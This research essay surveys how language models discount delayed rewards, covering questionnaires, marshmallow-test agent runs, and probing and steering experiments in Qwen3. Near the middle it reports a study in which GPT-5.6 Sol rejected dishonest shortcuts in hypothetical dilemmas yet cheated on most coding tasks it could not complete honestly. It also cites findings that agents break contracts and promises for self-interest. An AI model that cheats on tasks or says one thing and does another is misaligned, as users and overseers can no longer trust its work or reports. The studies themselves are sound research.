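*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a set of psychology tests given to 35 models, includes choices with and without an immediate reward. One question offers $500 now or $600 in 12 months, and another offers $500 in 12 months or $600 in 24 months. A model that took the $500 in the first case and the $600 in the second would show a static reversal. Another question offers $500 now or $700 in 24 months, to test for subadditive discounting.

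However, the study reports only a total score for each model. The score is 0 if the model always takes the later payment and 19 if it always takes the earlier one, so it measures impatience. A model that consistently preferred earlier payments would also get the point for the present-bias question. Readers would need the individual answers to tell which of the 35 models reversed their choices.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, report a separate result for hyperbolic discounting. They gave 20 models 1,000 pairs of questions, each with a near and a far version of the same choice, set in management scenarios. The models answered on a scale and could reason before choosing. If a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, the score for a pair is

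(a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂),

with the sign set so that a positive score indicates the expected bias.

The average score was 0.24, compared with zero for choosing at random, and no model had a negative average. GPT-4o scored 0.22, GPT-4o mini 0.03, and Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, 0.80. These scores are the most direct evidence that delaying both rewards makes language models more willing to wait.

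The scores don't show how often the models reversed their choices, though. On a seven-point scale, a drop from 7 to 5 would score 0.29, but both answers are on the same side of the midpoint. We also can't convert the scores into β, because they measure changes in a rating, not in the sum a model would accept.

The scores also only partly support the trend in *Utility Engineering*. If more capable models discount more hyperbolically because they have more present bias, their scores should be higher. Llama 3.1 partly fits this pattern, with scores of 0.11 for the 8B model, 0.41 for the 70B and 0.38 for the 405B. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.39, well above the more capable GPT-4o.

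Researchers could easily add a front-end delay to the questions in *Utility Engineering*. They would first need to check that a model responds to delay and extra money in the expected way, since most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* didn't. For a model that passes, they could find the smallest payment it chooses over $1,000 one month earlier, first with the $1,000 paid today and then with it paid in month 60. If the model discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per month, that payment should fall from $1,050 to about $1,013. If it stays at $1,050, the model is responding to the length of the gap and has no present bias, however well a hyperbola fits its other answers.

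## Language models that must keep waiting

A questionnaire records a model's choices at one moment, so it can reveal a static reversal but not a dynamic one, in which the model first chooses to wait for the larger reward and later switches to the smaller one. To find a dynamic reversal, a researcher needs a task with several steps that offers the smaller reward more than once.

The usual template is the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues developed at Stanford around 1970. A child can eat one treat at any time or wait, usually 15 minutes, to get two.

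### One question about a candy

Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, gave GPT-4 an early version of this test. GPT-4 played Janice, a small child who could have one candy now or wait two more hours for two, and completed the sentence "Janice decides to" ten times for each age. At age two Janice took the candy, at five she waited, and at three the answers were mixed. GPT-4 was more inclined to wait when the delay was 15 minutes, as in the original. Janice decides only once, so the answers show how patient GPT-4 makes a child of that age, but not whether the child would keep waiting.

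A second task has the same problem. GPT-4 played a student who must write a report on one of four days and miss the film shown that day, and the films get better each day. GPT-4 had to name the day the student would write the report. It named later days when the student had lower grades, which Coletta and colleagues count as procrastination.

For a comparison agent, they set the costs of missing the four films at 1, 2, 4 and 7. Suppose a student with these costs has β = 0.4 and δ = 1. On day 1, missing that day's film costs 1, while missing the next one counts as only 0.8, so the student plans to write on day 2. On day 2, writing costs 2 and waiting a day counts as 1.6. On day 3, the figures are 4 and 2.8, so a naive student keeps postponing and writes on day 4. A sophisticated student foresees this and writes on day 2. If asked on day 1 when they would write, both would answer "day 2", so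 a researcher would have to ask again each day to tell them apart.

### Simulated minutes

Researchers simulate waiting by telling the model that another minute has passed and asking it to choose again, though the real interval may be much shorter. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that a model computes nothing between messages, so it can infer how long it has waited only from the text.

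Telling a model the time may not affect its choices. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) studied when models decide to use a tool in conversations with time gaps of different lengths. Adding a note such as "2 minutes passed" to the messages brought most models no closer to people's judgements, and improved the rest by at most 4%.

A child waiting for a treat may get bored or hungry and may have the treat in view, but for a model only the text changes. After ten simulated minutes, the conversation contains ten of the model's own "I wait" replies. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found in 22 open-weight models that a model's earlier answer affects its answer to a related question, though not always towards agreement. A long run of "I wait" could therefore come partly from repetition rather than patience.

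### A marshmallow test for Gemini agents

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) turned the test into a task of 20 simulated minutes for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At each step the agent wrote down a thought, could ask itself a question, and then had to answer either "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating ended the run with a reward of 1, while waiting until the end gave a reward of 2.

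The researchers varied four things, which gave 64 conditions with 300 agents in each:

- whether the agent saw what the others in its group of six were doing
- whether it had to question itself before answering, or only could
- its age: child, adult, senior or none given
- its attitude to sweets: craving, liking, neutral or none given

Of the 19,200 agents, 12.5% ate at the first decision and 24.1% ate at some point. The rest waited to the end.

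The next table shows how each factor changed the odds that an agent still waiting would eat in a given minute. A number above 1 means the factor made eating more likely.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child, compared with adult | 66.3 |
| Senior, compared with adult | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets, compared with craves them | 0.28 |
| No attitude given, compared with craves them | 0.19 |
| Neutral, compared with craves them | 0.03 |
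| Had to question itself, compared with could | 1.42 |
| Alone, compared with seeing the others | 0.78 |

The last two effects are small in absolute terms. Agents that had to question themselves ate in 25.8% of runs, compared with 22.3% for agents that could choose whether to. Most of this gap arose at the first decision. Manakina and colleagues suggest that forced deliberation draws attention to the temptation. Agents that saw the others lasted to the end in 75.4% of runs, compared with 76.3% for agents on their own.

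The personas matter far more. When the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets, nearly all agents waited to the end. An agent that eats after reading that it is a child who craves sweets may just be playing the part, so most of the eating is weak evidence of how Gemini chooses without a role.

### Changed minds or occasional errors

More than half of the agents that ate did so at the first decision. These agents never chose to wait, so they were impatient but didn't reverse a choice. The rest, 11.6% of all agents, chose to wait at least once before eating.

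Discounting can't explain that behavior, though it looks like a dynamic reversal. In the marshmallow test the smaller reward is available from the start and only the larger one comes closer, whereas in the standard choice the smaller reward also starts far away and comes closer. With n minutes left, eating is worth 1 and waiting is worth 2 × d(n), which rises as n falls. For a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.04 per minute, waiting is worth 1.11 at the start and 1.67 with five minutes left. Whatever the discount curve, an agent willing to wait at the start should become more willing as time passes.

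A simpler explanation is that the agent has a small chance of making an error at each step. A constant 1.4% chance per minute over 19 minutes would end about 24% of runs, which matches the total. The timing doesn't match, though:

| | Constant 1.4% error rate | Reported or implied by the results |
|---|---|---|
| Ate at the first decision | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Ate at some point | about 24% | 24.1% |
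| Average risk per minute after the first decision | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Average wait in steps, including agents that never ate | 15.7–16.7 | 14.8 |

(The range in the last row depends on whether the first decision counts as a step. The study also gives a median time to eating of 14.8 steps, but this can't be the median among agents that ate, since most of them ate immediately.)

A single error rate for all agents is therefore wrong, but different constant rates for different personas could fit. For example, both reported shares would result if one agent in eight had a persona that made it eat at once and the rest had a 0.8% chance of an error in each later minute. As with the unknown hazard rate earlier, the average risk among agents still waiting falls over time because agents with high error rates drop out first, even if no agent's own risk changes.

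Telling whether an agent's own risk changes would require tracking the risk among agents that share both age and attitude. The published curves separate agents by age or by attitude, but not both, so each curve still mixes several groups.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) offers a way to compare some of these explanations. It uses a model's choices in games with several rounds to estimate a discount factor, the chance that the model looks only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat its last action, and its rate of random lapses. Applying this method to the marshmallow runs could show how much of the waiting is repetition, but it would be less useful for separating lapses from short-sighted planning. Until the last minute, an agent that looks one step ahead compares a reward of 1 for eating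 with nothing for waiting, so if it plans this way on a random 0.8% of steps, it behaves just like one that makes errors.

### Late eating in other models

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung extended the test to eight models and 84,540 runs, which seem to include the Gemini runs above. About 17% of the agents ate, and the effects of the setting changed. Whether agents could see the others made no difference overall (the odds ratio for agents on their own was 0.99), and forced self-questioning raised the odds of eating by only 10%. The child persona still raised the odds almost ninefold.

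The models also differed in when they gave in. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low risk of giving in throughout. Gemini and DeepSeek 3.1 gave in mostly at the start. The risk for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked at the start and again in minutes 14 to 19.

The second peak is the best evidence in either study against constant error rates. A mixture of agents with different constant rates can only produce a risk that falls over time, so in these two models the risk must have risen for at least some agents. But it rose when the second marshmallow was only a few minutes away, which is when any agent that discounts future rewards should find waiting easiest.

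The agents' written reasons also changed over the run. In the first minutes, 42.6% of those that ate cited an impulse or craving. In the last minutes, only 16% did, while 19.7% cited tiredness or boredom. Another 42.4% weighed costs and benefits, even though these strongly favoured waiting by then. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models are most likely reproducing how people write about self-control, without actually being depleted. They add that the task itself makes tiredness a more natural reason to give after a long wait.

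The sampling settings rule out rare slips in the answer itself. At each word, the program considered only the most probable options, up to a combined probability of 70%. If "wait" alone had at least that probability, the agent couldn't answer "eat". So an agent that ate had usually written a thought that made eating a likely answer, though chance could still have affected the wording of that thought.

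Asking a model the same questions again may also affect its answers. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven were patient at first. In the same conversation, the researchers then told the models to imagine being under pressure and to answer the same questions honestly. The estimated discount rate, k, rose 12.6-fold. The same wording raised it only 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation.

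This isn't a dynamic reversal, because no time had passed and the prompt had changed. Ozer and Nti conclude that a model responds to a repeated question as if it were a request to answer differently. The marshmallow test repeats its question at every step, which could make some agents more likely to eat, even though their earlier "I wait" replies make them more likely to keep waiting.

### Asking for a plan before the temptation

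In both marshmallow studies, the smaller reward is available from the start, so neither shows what an agent would have planned beforehand. No published test seems to have a language model state a plan before the smaller reward becomes available, or let it bind itself to waiting.

Several studies test commitments between agents instead. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language model agents made contracts and then broke them when convenient. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, report that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. Yan, Jiang and colleagues, in *Get It Cooperating*, study commitment devices as a way to make agents cooperate. An agent that breaks a promise to someone else may have intended to from the start, so these results don't show a conflict between its earlier and later preferences.

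Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) came closer to parts of the test in *What Do LLMs Want?*, where models searched for a job by accepting an offer or continuing to look. They could estimate discount factors from the models' choices, but a stable preference fitted these choices less well than it fitted those in simple one-step games. New offers also give the model a reason to stop searching, so accepting one after a wait isn't necessarily a preference reversal.

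*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks a model to predict what it will conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. A similar question about waiting could show whether a model is naive or sophisticated. Researchers would also need to observe the later choice, because models may not do what they say they would. In the second part of Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly.

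A small change to the marshmallow test would let it reveal preference reversals. The agent could have one marshmallow only at minute 10, or two at minute 20. At the start, every hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for two, because 2/(1 + 20k) is larger than 1/(1 + 10k) for any discount rate k. At minute 10, it takes the one marshmallow if k is above 0.1 per minute. An exponential chooser makes the same choice both times.

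The researcher could also offer at the start to remove the option at minute 10 in return for a smaller final reward. With k = 0.2 per minute, a sophisticated chooser would accept any final reward above 1.67 marshmallows. A naive chooser would refuse any reduction, as with the gym contract, so a refusal wouldn't show that a model is consistent. The link between commitment and self-knowledge is uncertain even in people. In *Time inconsistency, sophistication, and commitment*, Zhang and Greiner (2021) measured cognitive capacity as a sign of sophistication and detected no effect on whether time-inconsistent people chose to commit themselves in the laboratory.

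Two control groups would help isolate the effect of time. In the first, the researcher would repeat the question immediately after the agent states its plan, to measure how often the agent switches by error or because the question was repeated. In the second, the conversation would begin at minute 10 with no earlier plan in the text, to test whether having written "I will wait" makes the agent wait.

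## Whether a language model's time preference is stable

A model that always picks the option listed first will switch from the later payment to the earlier one when a researcher swaps their order. Because the model has no time preference, this switch isn't a preference reversal. Before counting a switch as a reversal, a researcher has to show that the model's choices express a time preference and that this preference stays the same when only irrelevant details change.

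### Four conditions

We can call a model's time preference stable if it meets four conditions:

- Presentation: the model makes the same choice when the researcher swaps the options or relabels them.
- Direction: the model is more willing to wait when the later payment grows, and less willing when the delay grows.
- Agreement: the model's choices imply roughly the same discount function when the researcher rewords the question, uses another method of elicitation or asks about something other than money.
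- Action: when the model carries out a task, it trades early results against later ones in the way its answers imply.

A model can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A model that always takes $100 now, for example, fully meets the first but fails the second. None of the conditions requires exponential discounting. A sliding hyperbolic agent abandons its plans, but it can still meet all four because a single value of k fits all its choices.

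The third condition covers only changes that shouldn't matter to the chooser. A model should respond to being given a persona, because it is then being asked for a different person's preference, and to news that a user is short of cash, which is a good reason to take money early. Several results described earlier are harder to justify. Models put a different price on an hour's wait when the same user asked in the first person, and GPT-4's discount rate varied with the language of the question.

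### Two measurements of the same model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues measured discount rates by giving the Kirby questionnaire to Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B. Each model played either a 35-year-old with a stable job or a heroin user in treatment whose details matched those of the patients in the original Kirby study. The models answered either in one word or after brief reasoning.

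For each of the 27 items, the researchers then kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model's answer flipped. If one k governed all of a model's choices, every item would flip at that k.

| Model and persona | k from the questionnaire | Median k from the search | Items that flipped, one-word answers | Items that flipped, with reasoning |
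|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 0.033 | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 9 | 13 |

(Both columns of k are per day and come from one-word answers.)

On the questionnaire, the models with the stable-job persona were five to eight times more patient than the human controls, whose k was 0.013. The heroin persona raised k by a factor of 1.6 in both models, close to the twofold difference between patients and controls. But neighbouring levels of the questionnaire differ in k by a factor of about 2.5, and each level has only three items, so a change in one or two answers could produce this increase. Between two and four of each model's 27 answers already disagreed with its fitted k.

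In the search, Qwen3-4B's median k was seven times its questionnaire k and slightly above the human figure, and its most extreme item flipped at 0.657. So whether this model is more or less patient than people depends on the method, and no single k describes it. The persona effect isn't reliable either, since the heroin persona lowered Qwen3-8B's median k.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret an item that never flipped as a sign of extreme impatience. This fits Qwen3-4B's choice of $31 today over $620 in a week, but it can't explain most of the items that never flipped for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's questionnaire k of 0.0016 means that it chose the later sum on about two-thirds of the items at their ordinary amounts, and a model that waits for $55 should also wait for $400. On those items, it probably kept waiting however small the later sum became. In one such case, it reasoned as the heroin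 user and chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

Reasoning also moved the two models in opposite directions. Qwen3-4B became less patient and less sensitive to the size of the reward. It repeated a stock sentence about immediate access to money, and once cited inflation as a reason to take $31 now rather than $85 in a week. When Qwen3-8B reasoned as the heroin user, it chose the delayed reward on 22 of the 27 original items and wrote that delaying gratification might help its recovery.

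The written reasons didn't always match the answers. Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. On another item, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925. It gave almost the same argument for taking the money today both times, so its reasoning supported only the first answer. The sharp threshold itself is expected, because the researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so its answer had to flip at some exact dollar amount.

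### Swapped options and deadlines

The same researchers gave 30 models 960 investment prompts each. Every prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. The prompts varied the order of the options, their labels and the scenario. Most also set a deadline and told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit within that time.

With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. A model should take it however patient it is, so these prompts test whether it uses the delays correctly rather than how much it values early money. The prompts without a deadline come closer to testing time preference.

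| Model | Chose the ten-year payment, no deadline, payment listed first | Same, payment listed second | Chose the ten-year payment despite a deadline of one to five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 100% | 92% | 47–53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 100% | 55–92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 92% | 0–3% |

About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that never uses a separate reasoning stage, chose an investment that couldn't pay out in time. It almost always picked the option listed first, so when the researchers swapped the options, its choice stayed the same in at most 6% of pairs. The size of the reward and the labels made almost no difference. In 95% to 100% of cases, the larger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose the payment that could arrive in time.

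Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled deadlines perfectly, but without one it usually picked whichever option came second. Someone nearly indifferent between the options might reasonably let the order decide, but nobody could be nearly indifferent at all three sums. Sonnet thus passes a test of understanding but fails the presentation condition, whereas Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 fails the test of understanding even though its answers without a deadline are steady.

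Those steady answers are also weaker evidence of a time preference than they seem. Waiting nine and a half more years for $100,000 instead of $20,000 pays about 18% a year, and the larger sums pay 33% and 40%. Anyone with an ordinary discount rate would wait for all three, so giving the same answer each time doesn't show whether a model responds to the amount. GPT-5.4 did respond to it, waiting in 62.5% of cases for $100,000 and in all cases for the larger sums.

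Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models pass the deadline test with a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", because the share of choices for the larger payment jumps from nearly 0% to about 99% at a deadline of ten years. But a model that reasoned correctly would show the same jump, since the larger payment arrives after exactly ten years. The better evidence for a crude rule is that the smaller Claude models, though not Opus, chose according to the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years. Moving the larger payment to year seven would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that reasons about the dates would then switch at seven years, while a model with a fixed rule would still switch at ten.

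### Longer waits that need less compensation

The presentation condition can also hold while the direction condition fails. One of the consistency tests in *Sparks of Rationality* checked the presentation condition by offering models $100 today or $105 tomorrow and then reversing the order. Models that reasoned before answering did better on the tests as a whole, but reasoning didn't fix their choices over time.

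For those, the researchers varied the sums and the dates, and fitted the usual logistic curve with two variables: the gap between the payments in days, and the premium, which is the extra money as a fraction of the earlier sum. If a chooser discounts the future, the combinations of gap and premium that leave it indifferent form an upward-sloping line.

With reasoning switched on, the extra money required to keep Qwen3-4B indifferent fell as the wait grew longer. No discount function that falls with delay can produce this, and most of the other models didn't show the expected pattern either. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, for which the amount rose with the wait, with or without reasoning. But switching reasoning on still changed the amount, so a model can require more compensation for longer waits and still fail to show a single discount rate.

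Some questions in this experiment could have tested for present bias, because they kept the gap at 14 days but varied whether it started today, in two weeks or in four weeks. The fitted curve uses only the length of the gap, so it combines these cases, and the published analysis doesn't compare them.

One of the published reasoning traces suggests why small models might behave so erratically. Qwen3-4B was given a choice between $20 and $30, both with no delay. Its reasoning went back and forth over whether an AI that can't receive money should have a preference. The reasoning ended in favor of answering "Indifferent", but the model's final answer was the $30.

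### Answers and actions

There is very little evidence on the fourth condition. Each experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues uses a single exchange, though they note that time preference matters most for agents that act over many steps. Ozer and Nti found a gap between answers and actions, but in cheating rather than in choices between dates.

A direct test could give a coding agent a fixed number of steps and let it either collect a small gain from each quick repair or first spend several steps building a tool that makes later repairs worth more. The researcher could compare the agent's choice with its answers to questions about the same trade-off. Those questions would also have to measure delay in steps, because a k measured in days from questions about money doesn't imply any particular k per step. A mismatch between the two wouldn't be evidence that the agent's time preference is unstable.

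### Locating time horizons inside a model

Even if the model's behaviour is this unsteady, its internal workings might contain a steadier preference. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has 36 layers. For each token, every layer takes in a list of numbers called activations, adds its own output to those numbers and passes on the result. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately.

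Rios-Sialer and colleagues first used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Their training data paired short-term and long-term answers to the same question without using words about time. For example, an organization could focus on "firefighting and troubleshooting" or on building its culture and capabilities. The model processed the question with one of the answers attached, and the probe classified that answer as short-term or long-term. At layer 26, the probe was right for 99.2% of answers that weren't in its training data. It also scored above 95% on a separate set that did mention times. A probe on the first layer was right about 80% of the time, so much of the difference between the two kinds of answer lies in the individual words.

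A probe can show that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the information affects the model's choice. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how far the choice moves. In one pair, the prompts differed only in that one had a deadline of eight months. The model took $20,000 in six months with the deadline and $500,000 in ten years without it.

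Across 71 such pairs, swapping the attention output of layer 24 removed about 56% of the difference between the two answers, more than swapping any other single component. The next most important components were the attention output of layer 21 and the MLPs of layers 35 and 31. Copying everything at the last token before the choice had little effect up to layer 19 but transferred almost the whole choice by layer 24. Estimating each component's effect from gradients, which takes less compute, gave a similar range of layers but showed the effect spread over very many components.

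Both prompts stated a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither did in ten. The patching therefore mostly shows where in the model a stated deadline affects the answer. In the ten pairs without a deadline, attention in layers 21 and 22 still mattered, but the MLPs had little effect.

The region also isn't specific to preferences. Patching identified many of the same layers when the model only had to classify a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term. In layers 19 to 31, a probe detected with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an earlier mistake, although it used a different direction in the activations.

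By the end of the user's message, the activations for different deadlines were also in order, from seconds to centuries. The model therefore had the information it needed to pick the investment that would pay out in time, but it still picked whichever came first.

### Changing choices by steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it processes text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average layer 26 activations for short-term answers from the average for long-term answers. They added multiples of this direction at various layers and measured the probability the model assigned to the long-term answer, compared with the short-term one, on 20 new prompts.

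The best setting, at layer 22, raised the score from 0.17 to 1.39. The score is a difference in log probability, so the researchers describe the change as multiplying the odds of the long-term answer by e^1.22, or about 3.4. But they averaged the log probabilities over the tokens in each answer, so 3.4 is the change for a typical token. If both answers were five tokens long, the odds of the complete answer would be multiplied by 3.4^5, or about 450. The score also doesn't measure how often the model would choose each answer. These prompts contrasted short-term and long-term aims, not dated payments.

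Steering also changed the model's replies to 13 open questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the replies from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). Steering moved the average rating by up to 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 towards the short term. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. Layer 26 was one of the worst layers to steer, even though the probe worked best there.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tested dated payments. The researchers derived the steering direction only from short-term and long-term answers, but they measured how many times larger a delayed payment had to be before the model would wait for it. Across 12 delays, the model required a median of 4.9 times as much when steered towards the short term as when steered towards the long term. At ten years, it required more than 56 times as much.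 Steering in a random direction had no consistent effect.

The researchers found that steering had little effect on the required payment at short delays and a large effect at long ones, as a change in the discount rate should. If steering simply made the model more inclined to answer "later", it should change the required payment by about the same factor at every delay. Under exponential discounting, a ratio of 56 at ten years corresponds to annual rates about 40 percentage points apart, with continuous compounding. Under hyperbolic discounting, the two values of k would have to differ by a factor of more than 56. Alternatively, the model may respond less to money at long delays, in which case a constant push towards "later" would also shift the required payment more at those delays.

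Steering a model along a direction for risk can also change these choices about time. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen trained a probe on prompts that led models to make cautious or risky choices between lotteries. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the models' implied discount rates, and steering towards caution raised them. The effect on how much the models kept for themselves in a sharing game was weak and varied between models. In a 2026 talk at the Metrics and Models seminar, Leng described the risk direction as approximately one-dimensional.

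Leng and Nguyen cite the opposite correlation in people, with more cautious people tending to be more patient. The models' pattern makes sense if they treat a delayed payment as one that might never arrive, as in the argument about an unknown hazard rate. A cautious chooser would then avoid the risk of waiting. In that case, steering would change the measured discount rate without changing how much the model values early money for its own sake.

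### A preference or a concept

These experiments show that researchers can change a model's choices about time by changing something inside it. The experiments don't establish whether the direction the researchers found is a preference or only a concept of the short and long term that the model uses when it reads and writes.

The case that a model has a time preference rests on how widely the effect generalizes. A direction learned from answers that involved no payments could raise or lower the amount of money a model required for waiting, with a larger effect at longer delays. If many different choices depend on one internal quantity in this way, that quantity plays the same role as a discount rate in a formula. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also point out that time preference in people has localized neural representations that predict behaviour and respond to intervention. It would be odd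 to ignore similar evidence from models.

The way researchers find the direction suggests that it represents a concept rather than a preference. The activations came from answers that the model read, not from answers it chose, so the probe would work equally well on a model with no preference between them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) has the same problem even though it builds a "myopia" direction from questions about money, such as whether to take $10 now or $100 in a week, because it also supplies both answers and compares the activations they produce. Adding a concept to a model's activations should make related text more probable, whatever the model values. The open-ended replies fit this explanation, since steering filled them with words like "resilient" and "future-ready", which the rating took into account.

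Deriving the direction from the model's own choices is one way to get closer to a preference. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths did this for risk in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They measured the model's preferences between gambles and looked for activations that matched them. For comparison, they built another direction from pairs of words about risk and safety. Repeating this comparison for time would show whether a direction based on a model's own choices predicts new choices better than one based on words about the short and long term.

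A researcher could also use steering to distinguish the two accounts by asking the steered model about other people's choices. Suppose a user says they discount at 5% a year and asks whether to take $100 now or $110 in a year. The correct answer is to wait, and Fish and colleagues found that recent models are very accurate on questions like this. If steering towards the short term changed only the model's own preference, the model should take the $100 when choosing for itself but still advise this user to wait. If it also advised the user to take the $100, steering would have changed how it handles time in general.

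Even if a direction passed this test, the model's preference might not be stable. Steering shows that a model's choices can move along a scale from impatient to patient. The preference is stable only if the unsteered model also stays near one point on that scale when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Qwen3-4B doesn't, since its discount rate differed sevenfold between two methods that used the same items. The larger models handle deadlines far better, but researchers have published much less about whether their discount rates are stable, apart from tests of order, labels and wording.

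## Preference, imitation or calculation error

Suppose a language model values $1,000 now the same as $1,050 in one month, $1,600 in a year or $4,000 in five years. These answers fit a hyperbola, and many researchers would call them present-biased. They could have at least three causes. The model may have a preference of its own, meaning a lasting disposition to give extra weight to immediate rewards. It may be imitating human text. Or it may be applying a constant discount rate but making arithmetic errors.

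Imitation could mean several things:

- Recall: the model has read about discounting experiments and repeats their findings.
- Playing a person: the model estimates what a typical person would choose, or the person in the prompt, and gives that answer.
- Text regularities: some words and numbers often occur together in text, and this affects the choice even if the model isn't representing anybody's preferences. For example, if people mostly write about large sums when they discuss long-term plans, a large sum could make the word "later" more probable.

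The table shows how these explanations differ.

| Explanation | Where apparent present bias should occur | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own preference | in dated choices of many kinds, including unfamiliar ones | very little, if the options and the chooser stay the same |
| Recall | in published questions and close copies of them | new amounts and new wording |
| Playing a person | wherever the model expects people to be present-biased | naming a different chooser |
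| Text regularities | wherever the words or numbers are associated with the present | rewording that keeps the meaning |
| Calculation errors | in any problem that needs repeated discounting, even if nobody has to wait | reasoning, a calculator or harder arithmetic |

More than one explanation can be true. A model could estimate a typical person's discount rate and then apply it incorrectly.

### The argument for imitation

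Imitation is the natural first guess for a system that learned from human writing. The argument needs four premises:

1. Language models give present-biased answers.
2. The text they learn from contains present-biased choices, or descriptions of them.
3. Training on this text makes models choose in the same way.
4. Nothing else is likely to produce the same answers.

The first premise is less secure than it sounds, because most of the studies described earlier did not include questions that would identify present bias. The best support comes from Malberg and colleagues, who found that models were more willing to wait when both options were further in the future. However, Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok estimated less present bias in models than in people from almost every country they compared.

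The second premise is true, but we can't infer from it what a model would learn. Textbooks and articles often describe present bias as a general fact about people, although experiments with money find almost none on average. A model would therefore show little present bias if it imitated people's actual choices about money, but a lot if it followed the descriptions. Human text also includes loan agreements, savings tables and finance textbooks, which use constant rates.

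In one case, a model seems to have imitated what is written about a group of people instead of how they behave. Heroin patients discounted more steeply than controls in the original Kirby study, but Qwen3-8B mostly chose to wait when it reasoned as a heroin patient. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* suggests that the model drew on writing about recovery, which recommends self-control. The model was also inconsistent in this role. On one item, it took $69 now over $1,380 in 91 days, and gave both buying drugs and avoiding relapse as reasons.

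Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, found direct evidence against a simple version of the third premise. They gave Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta, the questions from two human experiments and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The probabilities it assigned to the options explained 4% of the variation in people's choices in one experiment and 3% in the other. Training on a great deal of human text had not made this model choose as people do, at least when it had to answer immediately.

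The fourth premise fails if a model could come to resemble people without reading about them. Zhu and colleagues also tested this possibility, as described below.

### Models' explanations of their own answers

If a model is imitating a person, telling it what kind of person to imitate should change its choices. Mazyaki and colleagues gave models a one-sentence instruction to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and only two, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, responded well. In both, switching the instruction changed the average discount factor over the three weeks between the payments by close to 0.33, the largest difference the questions could measure.

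Following an instruction to play a part doesn't show that the two models were also playing one without it, since a person with firm preferences could follow the instruction too. The models made patient choices when answering as an AI, and Mazyaki and colleagues conclude from this that the models have internalized a future orientation. But writers often portray AIs as patient and calculating, so a model that was playing an AI might make the same choices.

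The researchers also asked models to explain themselves. DeepSeek had chosen to start waiting at question 7, which offered 14 cents in one week or 20 cents in four weeks. It first wrote that it would prefer to wait because the difference was large enough. When the researchers asked how it knew this, it wrote that it had no preferences and had estimated what a typical person would do. It cited the economist David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting, and claimed that people commonly start to wait for an increase of about 30%. (An increase from 14 to 20 cents is 43%.)

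DeepSeek also gave a different answer, question 5, when it was shown the list again. Its stated reasons were that it had no "stable internal state" and that both answers were plausible for a person. Qwen3 gave similar reasons after changing from question 5 to question 4, and Gemini described its answer as an illustration of how people typically respond.

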